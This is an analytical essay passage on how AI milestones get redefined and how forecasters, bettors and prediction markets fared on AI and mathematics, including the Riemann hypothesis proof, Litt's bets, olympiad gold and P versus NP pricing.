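People can also lower a standard to help AI meet it. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of conversation. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test by fooling 33 percent of its judges. The organisers had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark of 30 percent. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which made its poor English and gaps in knowledge easier to excuse.

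Language models have since done far better. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, judges who talked to a person and a machine at the same time picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some people take passing the test as a sign of intelligence, some say that the models have passed but aren't intelligent, and others deny that they have passed. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could hold a perfect conversation without understanding a word of it. A philosopher who agreed with him then can say now that a model passed without being intelligent, and although this may look like the AI effect, the philosopher's standard hasn't changed.

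Forecasters sometimes loosen their own predictions. Geoffrey Hinton's later, narrower version of his forecast about radiologists is easier to defend, but it wouldn't have justified his advice to stop training them. When Woit complained about OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, he was applying an existing standard, since the official problem statement had already excluded weak existence.

### Tsimerman's induction

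Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to learn to build theories too, because it has already passed two limits people had declared, first on mathematics and then on research. He may well be right, but he is generalizing from past cases, so the strength of his argument depends on which cases we count.

A claim that AI will *never* do something can be settled only by AI doing it. If we count only the settled claims, all of them will have been wrong, whether AI improves quickly or slowly. The claims that have held so far are left out because they could still be proved wrong.

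Dated predictions about AI can be wrong in either direction, and many have been too optimistic. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 John Zimmer, a founder of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Like Hinton's forecast about radiologists, neither prediction came true on time, although driverless taxis now operate in several American cities.

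The estimate from Laplace's rule depends heavily on which cases we count. With Tsimerman's two limits, both of which AI has passed, the rule gives a 3/4 chance that AI will pass the next one. If we add these three missed predictions as failures, AI has succeeded in two cases out of five, and the chance drops to 3/7, or 43 percent. Neither list is a fair sample. Tsimerman's cases are about whether AI will eventually do what people say it can't, while the missed predictions are about whether it will do something by a given date. The second question matters more to a student choosing a thesis topic.

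Some optimistic predictions with rough dates have done well. In late 2025, Terence Tao said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through conjectures by the hundreds or thousands, and that a few of them might be high-profile. OpenAI's October release came less than a year later. Tao's reason was that a capable enough model could work through the literature in bulk. Tsimerman's argument would be stronger with a similar reason to think that whatever let AI solve research problems will also let it invent good definitions.

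AI also doesn't pass milestones in the order people expect. In March 2025 Litt joked about a person who thinks that AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but that Apple won't deliver a Siri powered by a language model until 2027. Zvi notes that such a Siri now exists and runs on Google's model, but that it isn't good.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a named test

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as an early warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He had used it this way himself in December 2024, in a post that Zvi quotes. He told readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it, and to feel that way immediately because the news was predictable.

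The problem has also been used as an illustration rather than a test. Understanding AI recounts that in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material to do it. The story is about the danger of giving a powerful machine a harmless-sounding goal. Bostrom could have used another hard problem, and the story doesn't imply that any AI able to find the proof must be generally intelligent.

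A company that tries many famous problems can announce whichever one it happens to solve. Naming a problem in advance removes this kind of luck, and the same kind of luck weakens forecasts based on whichever science changed first. As Zvi points out, until November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

People work harder on a target once it has a name. Anthropic's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August involved 650 failed ideas and 60 subordinate copies of Claude to vet them, according to Scientific American. In September, OpenAI had its agents attempt all the open Millennium problems. If companies spend far more on the named problem than on others, success on it is weaker evidence of how the same models would do on the others.

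A test named long in advance can still measure the wrong thing. Chess was a named test for forty years before Deep Blue won, and the winning program could do nothing else. Claude is far more versatile than Deep Blue, but we know this from its other work. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly learn physics or write a decent letter, because human abilities tend to go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. If so, an AI that succeeds at the task humans find hardest may still fail at easier ones.

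The hypothesis did rather better as a test of mathematical originality. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. His answer set a demanding standard for AI eight months before the proof. Researchers had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, but Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that his first impression of the Riemann proof was of something "completely different". If mathematicians find a new connection in the proof but no new type of mathematics, it will still have met Tao's standard. Anyone who had agreed with Tao and then insisted on a new type of mathematics would be moving the goalposts.

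Some sceptics protected their beliefs by denying the result instead of changing the standard. In *The Strange, Dark Tale*, Singal (2026) describes a claimed refutation that appeared on the day of the announcement and spread among people who think recent AI advances are hype. The person who made the claim repeated it two days after the result had passed the independent checks.

Within hours of the announcement, people began looking for a problem to replace the Riemann Hypothesis as the standard. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) named P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. He accepted that the Riemann proof would probably stand and said he had always thought P versus NP deserved the top position. His choice is therefore a harder target rather than a retreat, but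 it is still a mathematical problem, so solving it would give little direct evidence about biology.

Eighteen minutes after Aaronson's post, one of his readers asked for better treatments for a few diseases and a workable fusion reactor, because the Riemann hypothesis "ain't going to pay the bills". These would be better tests of whether AI's ability extends beyond mathematics, if someone first writes down how much better the treatments must be and by when.

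## Bets, resolution criteria and the forecasters' record

For years, forecasters have written tests for AI, many of them about mathematics, with a deadline for each. Enough of those deadlines have now passed to check how well people predicted what AI would do.

### Fixing a standard in advance

A usable forecasting question needs written criteria, a deadline, a judge, and a rule for what happens if the test becomes unusable. Even a simple question can be hard to resolve. In February 2026, people bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. She appeared and danced, but it was unclear whether she was singing. According to Fortune (2026), the betting exchange Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before trading stopped, so a Yes contract that could have paid a dollar paid 26 cents. Its rival Polymarket ruled that she had performed,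 which some traders disputed.

Careful drafters try to anticipate such cases. In one current bet on whether American economic growth will take off, the parties measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They also count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes similar precautions in a survey that asked 421 people to predict AI's progress during 2025. For the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the survey counted only scores from a single attempt at each problem, because working programmers can't submit five fixes and keep the one that does best on hidden tests. It also tied a question about Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, to the original 40 tasks in case the makers changed them.

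Even so, one of their questions became hard to resolve in April 2025, when OpenAI replaced the rating system it relied on. The question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that it would resolve as ambiguous, so no forecasts on it would be scored. But the final results, which Epoch AI published with the organisers, count it as a Yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old description of "high". The median forecaster had given this a 30 percent chance, and whether that counts as a miss depends on a ruling that the organisers changed after the forecasts were in. The second ruling is defensible, but a rule for such cases written in 2024 would have been better.

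Strict wording can cause as much trouble as loose wording. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires a peer-reviewed proof in a prestigious journal. In February 2026 its few traders put the chance of "no proof" at 75 percent. Several independent programs have now checked a proof, but if no journal publishes it in time, the market could still resolve to "no proof". The Clay Mathematics Institute has a similar problem with the rules for its million-dollar prize. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate the AI era and that the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge qualifies.

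### "Weakly general AI"

Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, asks when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. Since those words could mean almost anything, the question replaces them with four tests:

- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest;
- solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense;
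- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus also requires the system to be "unified", so that four specialised programs joined together would not qualify. For example, the system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem.

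In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, passed on a claim that only the Atari game was left of the question's four tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the claim was that GPT-4.5 had passed the conversation test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. But the question requires a single model to pass every test, though a newer model could presumably pass those three. The SAT test also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more, though outsiders can't check. The conversation test is based on the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, so somebody has to guess what its judges would have said. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this was always the hardest of the four tests, because it is the only one in which people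 are trying to make the machine fail.

Under Metaculus's criteria, an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might not count as weakly general if it is bad at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Metaculus forecast was once 18 October 2025, which has now passed. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on No because of the game and the "unified" clause, which was a sensible bet on the question's wording. People who quote the Metaculus date as the date of general AI should therefore be read as partly quoting a forecast of when an AI will play this game well enough to meet the criteria.

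### Litt's two bets

The best-known bet on AI and mathematics is between Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician, and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize. In March 2025 Litt started a sarcastic thread about the claims people were making for AI, and Besiroglu joined the discussion and proposed the bet.

Besiroglu staked $250 that AI would be able to write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, by 2030. Litt staked $750 that it wouldn't. At those odds the bet was worth taking for Litt if he put the chance below 25 percent, and for Besiroglu if he put it above. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the terms:

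- The best models of March 2030 must be capable of producing papers in number theory at the level of those the *Annals* published in 2025.
- They must work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper may use up to $100,000 worth of computing.
- Litt decides whether the papers are good enough.

The budget and the ban on guidance are well drafted, since they rule out a paper that a mathematician mostly wrote or that cost more than a research group. During the negotiations, Litt said AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by then but was unlikely to produce one alone. The Riemann proof wouldn't count, because Alpöge steered it.

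The bet's weak point is that the judge had $750 at stake. The parties also remember the standard differently. In a February 2026 statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt describes it as the level of "the best few papers" of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. The *Annals* publishes dozens of papers a year, so this could be a noticeably higher bar, and a less honourable judge could have used the difference to avoid paying for years.

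Litt, by contrast, came to expect more of AI. In July 2025, after the olympiad gold medal, he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, in a passage that Willison quotes. He named obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but acknowledged that companies might soon overcome some of them. He told Scientific American that the models' results on the First Proof problems in February 2026 were better than he had expected, and that month he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." By April, traders on Besiroglu's Manifold question gave AI a 63 percent chance. Litt conceded in early August, days after OpenAI published its ten results and more than three years before the deadline.

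In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the professor explained that in 2025 the models already knew far more mathematics than any person. A person who knew that much would have been doing excellent research, but the models weren't, so he concluded that they lacked some important abilities. These turned out to be easier to acquire than he had expected, and some were unnecessary because the models could make up for them with their superhuman abilities. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now thinks the models' best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do.

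By Litt's own account, no AI had met the standard when he conceded, but he expected one to do so very soon. The concession is good evidence of how far a well-informed sceptic had changed his mind, but it doesn't justify listing the standard as met in August 2026. His second mistake matters more for forecasts about other fields. He chose *Annals* papers as a sign of general mathematical ability, and they turned out not to be a reliable one.

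Besiroglu himself once expected slower progress. In 2022 he and Matthew Barnett, the critic of analogies, offered to bet at even odds that AI would pass at most one of a list of milestones by 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists several of them, including a score of 80 percent on every part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. One of the pair later said on Manifold that his timelines had been too long, and that he hadn't noticed they would lose the bet unless progress slowed a lot from existing trends.

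Litt's other bet was with Matt Schwartz, who wagered $200 at even odds on 21 December 2024 that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis itself by the end of 2026. Litt lost with about six weeks to go, according to Zvi, who points out that he could very easily have hedged. If contracts that paid a dollar in the event of a proof had been selling for 5 cents, Litt could have bought 200 of them for $10. He would then have lost only $10 in all if the proof came, and won $190 if it didn't.

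It was still a good bet to accept. For someone who thought in 2024 that a proof by 2026 had a 5 percent chance, the expected gain was $180. Losing one bet doesn't show that the 5 percent estimate was wrong, because events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen.

### Olympiad gold

An earlier bet involved no money. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long argued about whether AI would improve abruptly or along fairly smooth trends. In late 2021 they looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and found one in whether AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16 percent.

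The terms of Yudkowsky's bet started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI systems that required the winner to be open source before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky noticed the problem with this requirement and made clear that he was forecasting technical capability, whatever the release policy. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, but neither was open source, so he would have lost under the original rule.

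They had also agreed how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had thought a gold medal at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so Christiano had said that one would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should therefore have moved to about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. That is a modest change for such a famous result, which both men had thought unlikely. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92/0.84), or 0.13 bits. Christiano had also given AI less than a 4 percent chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, and neither system solved it.

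Professional forecasters did worse than either of them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. The median superforecaster expected the win in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Knowing the subject helped in this case, since the experts gave the actual outcome almost four times as much probability.

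The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts. In late 2025 its median member gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year later. The panel had thought the event more likely than not, so it wasn't exactly wrong, but it spread that 60 percent over fifteen years. The superforecasters' more specific forecast, which gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, did badly.

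These misses are all in the same direction because they share a cause. AI became good at mathematics faster than most people expected, so every question about AI and mathematics resolved earlier than forecast. Because the misses aren't independent, they are weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress than their number suggests.

### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey, which Binksmith and colleagues ran, is more useful for this purpose because it covered more than mathematics. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025:

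| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 matches an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
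| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The two forecasts that look almost perfect owe their accuracy partly to luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 scored about 24 percent on FrontierMath. People who had answered before the announcement gave a lower median forecast for the end of 2025, which therefore proved too low within weeks. Later answers raised the overall median to 40 percent.

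The respondents weren't typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would go extremely badly. Yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew nearly fivefold from a corrected starting point. They also expected about three times as much public concern as there was. People with short timelines were no more accurate overall than people with long ones.

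The forecasters also expected faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred, which puzzled Epoch. OpenAI found a likely reason in its February 2026 audit. If the tests for about one problem in six reject correct solutions, an honest programmer who made no mistakes would score only about 84 percent, so a forecast of 88 percent was too high.

Forecasters can overestimate the speed of one change and underestimate the speed of another in the same year, even when they have the same picture of AI. Hinton overestimated how quickly AI would change radiology, and the superforecasters underestimated how quickly it would improve at the olympiad. The survey's biggest proportional errors came on the two questions about the world outside the laboratory, revenue and public concern. Two questions prove very little, but what AI will do to physics departments is a question of that kind, and forecasters have no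 series of past scores to extend when they try to answer it.

### A median date and a chance this year

In November 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, based on 21 forecasters. By July 2026 the median was in the 2040s. Zvi reports that it was 2035 just before the proof, and adds that the forecasters probably expected a somewhat earlier date, because many of them don't update their forecasts.

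The same blog reproduces a list of failed predictions. In one, made 35 days before the announcement, Terence Tao says the hypothesis needs something beyond current AI and suggests "maybe 2050". The quotation is second-hand and has a gap in the middle. Still, Tao had predicted a year earlier that AI would settle conjectures by the hundreds, so he must have known how quickly it was improving.

A median of 2035 means that forecasters thought a proof was as likely to come before 2035 as after it. That doesn't rule out 2026, so it would be misleading to say that Metaculus was nine years out. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question about Millennium problems, had a median of July 2036 in July 2025. The same forecasters gave a 27.8 percent chance that it would happen before 2030, and an 8.6 percent chance that it wouldn't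 happen until after January 2070.

To turn a median into a chance for a short period, we have to assume something about how the probability is spread. The simplest assumption is a constant chance per day. If the median is nine years away, the chance that the event happens within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/9)

which is 7.4 percent for the first year and 0.8 percent for the first forty days. A forecaster with a median of 2035 should therefore have been very surprised by a proof in November 2026, but less surprised than Claude. Asked about a forty-day window, Claude had put the chance at 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". The constant-chance forecaster gave the event about 17 times as much probability. Claude later identified its biggest mistake as failing to consider why someone was asking. People rarely ask whether a 167-year-old problem will fall in the next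 forty days unless they have heard something.

The median forecast fell by more than twenty years in twelve months, which is more worrying than its final value. Forecasters who expect to shorten their forecast again next month should shorten it now, because they already expect the evidence that would change their minds. The fall is consistent with forecasters reacting to each result without allowing for the next, though a run in one direction can also happen by chance.

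Some people did name the right date. In July 2026, someone calling himself Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is solved on 21 November 2026, the day outside groups confirmed the proof. But in the same story, someone posts a claimed proof in January 2027 that P equals NP, and Gödel's theorem is overturned in February. Thousands of people post dated predictions about AI, and we heard about this one because its date matched.

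A forecast can also be correct for the wrong reasons. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* put the chance at 5 percent. Since Anthropic's mathematician found the first proof, the market should resolve No, and traders who bet No because they thought the problem was far beyond AI will win play money.

### The market on P versus NP

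After the Riemann proof, the implied chance on real-money markets that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within a week, according to the writer Patrick McKenzie. Zvi, who quotes him, calls this an overreaction but thinks 5 percent was too low.

Neither of them defines "resolved", and without a definition the price can't be interpreted. A related market shows how much the terms matter. In June 2026 Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed a 13 percent chance of an award before 2028. A bet on that outcome wins only if the Clay institute officially announces a prize, and peer-reviewed publication alone isn't enough. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* describes the institute's two-year wait after publication. An award before 2028 would therefore need a paper published before 2026,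 and nobody had solved any of the six remaining problems by then. Unless the institute waived its rules, the price should have been close to zero, however good AI became.

A price of 50 percent is absurd if the P versus NP market has terms like these, but it deserves a closer look if the market requires only a proof that experts or a program have verified, which is how Zvi reads the terms.

Bayes's rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. New evidence multiplies the old odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

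1/19 × likelihood ratio = 1, so likelihood ratio = 19

The week's news justified the jump to 50 percent only if it was 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is solved before 2028 as in a world where it isn't. Going above 50 percent required a ratio higher than 19.

This limits how much anyone could have expected the news. The probability of two things together can't exceed the probability of either alone, so the new probability of a resolution is at most the old one divided by the chance of the news. A forecaster who moves from 5 percent to 50 must have given the news a chance of 10 percent or less. Zvi makes the same point when he says that anyone who expected a Riemann proof in 2026 shouldn't update so much on getting one. Most forecasters had given the proof far less than a 10 percent chance, so they were within the limit.

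The news has to be relevant to P versus NP as well as surprising. Suppose, for simplicity, that P versus NP can be solved before 2028 only if AI is already good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Let s be the chance that AI is that good, and q the chance that, if it is, P versus NP is solved before 2028. The right price is s × q before the news and q after it, because the news raises s to 1. Prices of 5 percent before and 50 percent after therefore mean that q is 50 percent and s was 10 percent.

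The 10 percent looks too low. By mid-November AI had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, among many other results. A trader who had followed the year's results might reasonably have put s at 30 percent. If she also put q at 50 percent, she should have been willing to pay 15 cents for a contract that cost 5. On this reading, the earlier price was wrong, and traders were catching up with what they should have known in October.

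It is harder to say whether q should be 50 percent. Alpöge had Stepanov's argument to start from, but P versus NP has no comparable starting point, and computer scientists have proved that several broad families of techniques can't settle it. Aaronson had always ranked it above the Riemann hypothesis. If q is only 10 percent, a trader with s at 50 percent was right to pay 5 cents before the proof and should pay 10 cents now, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 19.

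Other evidence supports a higher price. In October OpenAI claimed a method for solving 3-SAT, a famous family of hard puzzles, faster than a well-known conjecture allows. According to Claude's summary of the claim, which Twyman passes on in *Another AI Breakthrough*, it doesn't settle P versus NP, but Ryan Williams of MIT thinks computer scientists should now take the possibility that P equals NP more seriously. The people who proposed the conjecture are among those reviewing the work. But this was a reason for a higher price in October, and traders had weeks to act on it before the jump.

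Traders may also have been acting on rumours. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) mentions unsubstantiated talk that week of advances in factoring large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of the world's encrypted data. Zvi stayed out of the market partly because he didn't think he had better gossip than the people buying. His caution was reasonable, because rumours also preceded OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. If some traders had private information, the Riemann proof need not explain the whole factor of 19. As of 27 November, P versus NP was still unsolved.

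The prices for different dates don't fit together very well either. The market gave a 16 percent chance of a resolution before 2027, which was then 37 days away. A constant daily chance that added up to 50 percent by the end of 2027 would give only about 6 percent by the end of 2026. Zvi thinks the 16 percent is too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low. In May, Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* stood at 45 percent. Within six months, real-money traders were giving slightly higher odds for a deadline 22 years earlier.
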